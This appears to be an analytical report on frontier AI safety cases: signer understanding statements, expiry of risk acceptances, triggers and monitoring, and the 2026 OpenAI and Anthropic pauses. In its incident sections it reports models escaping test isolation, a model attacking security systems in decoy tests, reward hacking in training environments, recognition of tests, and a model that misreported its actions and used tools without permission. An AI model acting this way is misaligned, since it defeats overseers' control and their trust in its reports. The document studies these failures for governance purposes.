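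The auditor is also useful because managers tend to pass on good news. Campos and colleagues warn that this can leave senior executives with only a small part of the information they need. An auditor can read the logs and talk to the engineers directly. Staff also need a way to report problems anonymously, since they may notice something that no audit was designed to find.

This separation should stop one person from approving their own work. It does not ensure that any of them understands the safety case.

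### Signers who do not understand what they sign

A safety case used to be decent evidence that its writers understood the system, because it was hard to write one without that understanding. Developers now work faster and can use AI to draft the documents, so a company may have a polished argument that nobody fully understands. To remedy this, Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) that decision-makers complete a Personal Understanding Statement before approving anything. The statement is a small safety case whose main claim is that the decision-maker understands enough to make this particular decision.

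The signer has to understand four things, shown here with examples from the paper's trial at RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker that wants to use a coding agent:

| Object of understanding | What it covers | Example at RobotCorp |
|---|---|---|
| Safety justification | The argument and evidence that the system is safe enough | Why five new controls can stand in for Google's internal oversight |
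| System in context | The system and the setting it will work in | How bad code could reach a robot and injure someone beside it |
| Decision | What the decision is for, and what follows if it is wrong | Whether to pay for more safety controls before deciding on deployment |
| Choice of decision | Why the company is making this decision instead of another | Why it wants an AI agent when it could train its engineers or outsource the work |

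Someone could understand the first three perfectly and still approve the wrong thing. For example, if better training would make RobotCorp's engineers just as productive, the company might not need to accept any risk from an AI agent.

For each of the four, signers have to demonstrate five capabilities. The trial team devised tests such as these:

- **Reason:** say which claims in the safety case could disappear without changing the decision.
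- **Explain:** write a page about the risks for a production-line worker with no safety training.
- **Predict:** say which claims would weaken if the company halved the number of people overseeing the agent. An expert keeps the proposed change secret until the test.
- **Challenge:** find errors that an expert has planted in the analysis.
- **Revise:** say what new evidence would reverse the recommendation.

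No chief executive could do all this for every part of a long safety case. The statement therefore distinguishes direct grasp, where signers can reconstruct and defend a part themselves, from warranted deference, where they rely on someone else. Signers who defer must still know what that part contributes to the argument and give good reasons for trusting the people who understand it. "The safety team approved it" would not be enough. A chief executive may rely on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues leave open how someone at the top could show that such a chain of trust is sound.

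The statement ends with a register of what the signer does not fully understand. For each entry, the signer states how well they understand the issue and whether their decision depends on it. If the decision doesn't depend on it, the signer only has to record the gap. Otherwise, the signer has to learn more, justify relying on someone who understands the issue, or refuse to decide.

Here are two invented entries for the coding-agent company, whose chief operating officer, Jane Cole, has to accept the risk:

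| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Item | How reliable is the finding that reviewers miss 1 flaw in 200? | How does the model inside the agent turn a request into code? |
| Grasp | Partial. I know the estimate uses this figure, but not how far off it could be. | Its role only |
| Does the decision depend on it? | Yes. The board's limit is 0.2 serious flaws a year, and the estimate is 0.12. | No. The estimate comes from counting flaws in finished code. |
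| Direct grasp or deference | Deference, but not yet justified. The only person who has checked the figure works for Ann Reed. | Deference to the model's developer |
| Resolution | I will not sign until an independent statistician has calculated the range and I can explain it. | Recorded. No action unless the company changes how it measures flaws. |

The first entry would uncover a real problem, because reviewers could plausibly miss as many as 2.75% of flaws. At that rate, about 0.66 of the agent's 24 serious flaws a year would go live, more than three times the board's limit. The company's earlier upper figure of 0.43 allowed for the uncertainty from the small audit but not from the small test of the reviewers. Cole only has to admit that she can't do this calculation and that it matters.

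The second entry shows a weakness in the method. Signers judge for themselves whether a gap matters, and that judgement may require the knowledge they lack. Cole's "no" is reasonable if the agent wrote the audited code in the course of ordinary work. Someone who had never heard that models can recognise tests might give the same answer about a case built on test results, and be badly wrong. An expert should therefore check every "no" in the register.

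In the trial, four team members worked on RobotCorp for 12 weeks, each taking one of the four objects. One admitted not understanding "at all" where the safety case's 1 in 10,000 probability came from, and recorded that the decision depended on that figure. An ordinary signature would not have revealed this. The team found that writing the statements exposed gaps even among people who had helped build the case.

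The tests' designers have not yet tried them on decision-makers, so nobody knows whether executives would pass, or whether those who passed would decide better. Some of the tests also let signers mark their own answers, which seems unwise when the signer wants to launch. A developer could start with the planted-error test, which needs only a draft safety case, an expert to insert a few mistakes, and an executive who has agreed to look for them.

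## When does a signed acceptance stop being valid?

A signed acceptance should end on a fixed date, when one of its assumptions fails, or when the company uses the system in a new way, whichever comes first. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that an important assumption had failed and stopped some of their work. Much of that work restarted within weeks under stricter rules. The companies' posts about the pauses describe the new safeguards in some detail but do not name the people who decided to stop or restart.

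### Why an acceptance has to end

Suppose Jane Cole, the chief operating officer at the invented coding-agent company, accepts the risk from the agent on 1 December 2026. The estimate she accepts depends on one version of the model, two particular reviewers and the attacks known that autumn. By the following summer, the developer may have updated the model, engineers may have connected the agent to the payments system, contractors may have started using it, and attackers may have published a new trick. The document she signed will still give the risk as 0.12 serious flaws a year, although any of these changes could have made that estimate wrong.

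The estimate can go out of date even if the agent and the reviewers stay the same. It is based on 12,000 changes a year, and if engineers use the agent more, the expected number of flaws rises in proportion. At 20,000 changes a year, the expected number reaches the board's limit of 0.2.

### Expiry dates, triggers and changes of scope

An expiry date is the simplest way to end an acceptance, and US federal agencies already use one for many computer systems. The acceptance lapses unless someone renews it, even if nobody has noticed a problem. But a safeguard can fail the day after a renewal. If failures are equally likely at any time and only the renewal check finds them, a failure will go unnoticed for half the interval on average, which is six months with annual renewals and about six weeks with quarterly ones.

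A renewal also has to test the assumptions again. When Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report, one of the filters it relied on was off for part of its traffic, and writing the new report had not exposed this.

A trigger ends the acceptance as soon as a stated assumption fails. In the coding-agent example, the acceptance could lapse if any change goes live without both reviewers' approval. Google DeepMind's scheming case had no measurable trigger of this kind. A trigger can end the acceptance within minutes, but only if somebody is watching for the failure.

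A change of scope ends the acceptance because the signer never agreed to the new use. Buhl and colleagues define deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and note that it comes in many types and degrees. A developer might let customers use a model through its own servers, or publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Someone who accepted the risk of access through the developer's servers has not agreed to the risk of publishing the weights, which the developer cannot reverse.

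Scope often changes too gradually for anyone to notice. Cole's acceptance should list the permitted tools and users and set a maximum of 20,000 changes a year, so her staff can tell when they have exceeded its limits. It should also specify what happens when it ends. Switching off a coding agent is only inconvenient, but abruptly switching off a system a hospital relies on could hurt people, so the hospital would need a safe fallback. Whoever has the authority to accept the original risk should also decide whether to lift a suspension. Otherwise, a manager under pressure to meet a deadline could restart work that a more senior person had stopped.

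### How to tie a measurement to a claim

UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, offers a way to write triggers. It attaches safety performance indicators to claims in the safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and if the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is no longer true, even if nobody has been hurt.

Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, distinguishes these indicators from ordinary measures of performance. A company might report that its cars leave cyclists an average of 1.8 metres of space, which sounds safe, but a few of those passes could be at 20 centimetres. If the safety case claims that cars pass within a metre of a cyclist no more than once in 10,000 times, the indicator has to count those close passes. A rate of three in 10,000 would show that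 the claim is false, even if no car had hit anyone yet.

Choosing the threshold means trading off false alarms against missed problems. Suppose the coding-agent company plants 20 flaws a month to check that its two reviewers still miss only 1 in 200. At that rate, at least one planted flaw will get past them in about 10% of months. If the second reviewer stops paying attention, the miss rate could return to the 6% the company found with one reviewer, and at least one planted flaw would then get through in 71% of months.

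With a threshold of one missed flaw, the company can expect about one false alarm a year and has a 92% chance of noticing the inattentive reviewer within two months. Raising the threshold to two would reduce false alarms to about one in 20 years, but the company would notice the problem in only 34% of months. The earlier warning seems worth one false alarm a year.

Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed applying this method to frontier AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). In other industries, engineers usually finish a safety case before the product enters service, and updating it by hand is expensive. Under the proposal, software links claims to the indicators and records they depend on. When one of these changes, the software identifies the claims that may no longer hold, and people decide whether to revise the safety case or change the system. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated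 this on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. If a new tool raised the model's score on a hacking test above the threshold, the developer would know which parts of the argument to re-examine.

They stress that the original argument still has to be right, especially when the possible harm is severe. An indicator that counts disasters would warn too late. The software also can't monitor an assumption that nobody has connected to a measurement.

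### What stopped in July and August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under evaluation had reached real outside systems, so the assumption that the tests were isolated was false.

OpenAI described its response in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. Anthropic described its own in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. The work they stopped included:

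| Work that stopped | When | Condition for restarting | What restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: use of frontier models in research computing clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | Immediately after the July incident | Engineers check each job separately and add controls where necessary | Some jobs; a significant number were still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | For two weeks after the incident | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and stricter alignment standards | Smaller-scale work, under stricter controls |
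| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | New safety and security requirements, with more evidence of alignment | The run restarted on 28 August; some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations of unreleased models | After the July incidents; only briefly for internal ones | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, stronger isolation and new rules for outside testers | Internal and external evaluations, by 31 August |
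| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | For several weeks | A new automatic monitor; manual review for some environments | Most reinforcement learning, by 31 August; some high-risk environments were still paused |

Neither company gave the exact date its pauses began. All three posts attribute the decisions to "we". OpenAI's leadership probably approved the restart on 28 August, because the company's *Preparedness Framework* lets leadership approve or reject recommendations on safeguards. Outsiders still cannot look up which executive accepted the risk that day, or what evidence that person had.

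The incidents also showed which assumptions nobody had been monitoring properly. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of each test environment. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally only had automated systems review a sample of the records afterwards. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate, so a developer should treat a serious incident at a competitor as a trigger to recheck any assumption they share.

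Anthropic now wants outside testers to confirm that the environment is isolated before every cyber evaluation, so the assumption of isolation in effect expires after each run. Testers should also have the model try to break out under close supervision before the evaluation starts, which is a much better check than reading the configuration.

OpenAI had not monitored all of its training and other uses of models with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The trigger is well designed because work stops when staff are unsure, but OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20%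 to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

A trigger can fail when people can easily dismiss it, as happened at Anthropic. In April 2026, the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because new ones were arriving faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as tasks that rewarded cheating, and required every repaired environment to be certified again before another training run could use it. But human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In August, Anthropic said it was tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

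The incidents also weakened the case for any acceptance that relied on Anthropic's earlier pre-release audits, including for models that customers were already using. Stopping the tests did not fix this. Anthropic later wrote that those audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without going out of bounds.

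### When a new ability ends an acceptance

OpenAI had a second reason to keep some work on hold. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. Models at the Critical level need safeguards even during development, so OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools before confirming that the model had reached that level.

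It confirmed this on 1 September, after Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI still judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, with tighter limits on access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

Part of its evidence came from decoy tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI gave percentages rather than the number of tests, so readers can't work out how high Astra's true rate might be. Astra's result would also be weaker evidence if it recognised the decoys.

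A developer can also pause access to a model when it behaves in ways that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in new ways. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring access. The restored access was more limited than before and was based on evidence that had not existed when the first trial began.

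### A safety case before training continues

On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a model in training gained limited internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The safeguards introduced in August had therefore not made the isolation assumption reliable. A restart should require a new acceptance with its own triggers, because a repaired safeguard can fail again.

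OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training on 28 September. They cover reinforcement learning, during which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not cover internal or external deployment. Before starting or continuing a frontier run, the developer would have to address three subjects:

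- **Alignment training.** The developer finds and repairs tasks that reward cheating. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests, and sets a level at which this blocks further progress.
- **Containment.** The developer isolates the model behind several layers of security and keeps attacking those layers to find gaps. It stores records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
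- **Monitoring.** The developer watches for known kinds of misbehaviour during the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert by a set deadline, the run pauses automatically.

The approval rules are stricter than those in OpenAI's 2025 framework. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone other than the safety case's author writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

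The veto lets the head of safety refuse, not just advise, although all of these people still work for the company. Senior leaders in charge of a run also answer directly for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. For the reviews to encourage caution, the company will have to reward leaders who delay a run for good reasons as well as those who finish one without an incident.

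The guidelines also provide for ending an approval. The developer needs a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. To use the plan, staff must know which runs depend on which assumptions. For example, if ten runs share one isolation system, a flaw in that system should stop all ten. Cârlan and colleagues' method could help staff identify these dependencies.

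OpenAI called these its current best practices and said it was still implementing them, so they are not yet a firm promise about every run. It also acknowledged the "emergent complexity" that comes with each new level of capability. This is a good reason to reopen the safety case whenever a model's abilities jump, since the old evidence may have little bearing on the new behaviour.

### The refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

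Also in late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Mowshowitz) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had got worse in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

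At the start of the month, OpenAI praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope, but the next version was worse at this. Acceptance of one version therefore shouldn't extend to its successor, even if the two have similar names and come out only weeks apart.

The decision is evidence that someone at OpenAI can say no to a planned release. It is weaker evidence that the company would refuse to release a model that customers wanted. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI therefore had both safety and commercial reasons to say no. A harder test would be a model that customers like but that poses a serious risk to other people.

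OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base model. That is reasonable, because the additional training may have caused the problems, but the developer should have to show that the problems are gone. OpenAI had paused the training of some models after the incident on 20 September, but GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of them, so ending that pause did not reverse the decision.

### Developments by December 2026

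OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out three stages in a model's life: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage, so an acceptance for one stage does not carry over to another.

The argument for safety also changes between stages. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation, and it now thinks frontier training should happen without live internet access. Once staff or customers use the model, it needs to reach more systems, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. An approver who renewed the research acceptance unchanged would be relying on isolation that no longer existed. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves unclear when the group must be involved.

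OpenAI can also stop research work faster than before. IT之家 reports that its new "Control Room" can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though somebody still has to notice the problem and give that order. The control is part of the shared computing system, so it works even if a research team has not built its own off switch.

The outside assessors who signed agreements with OpenAI in November may find reasons to end an acceptance. Apollo Research will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Evidence against either claim should reopen any safety case that relies on it. Transluce will see some safety case documents, and METR will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. But Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI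 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The assessors might therefore never find out if managers ignored a trigger that required a pause.

OpenAI has since proposed a trigger for the whole industry. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor the model. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

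OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and partly on other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while its score barely changed, and an acceptance tied to that score alone would stay in force.
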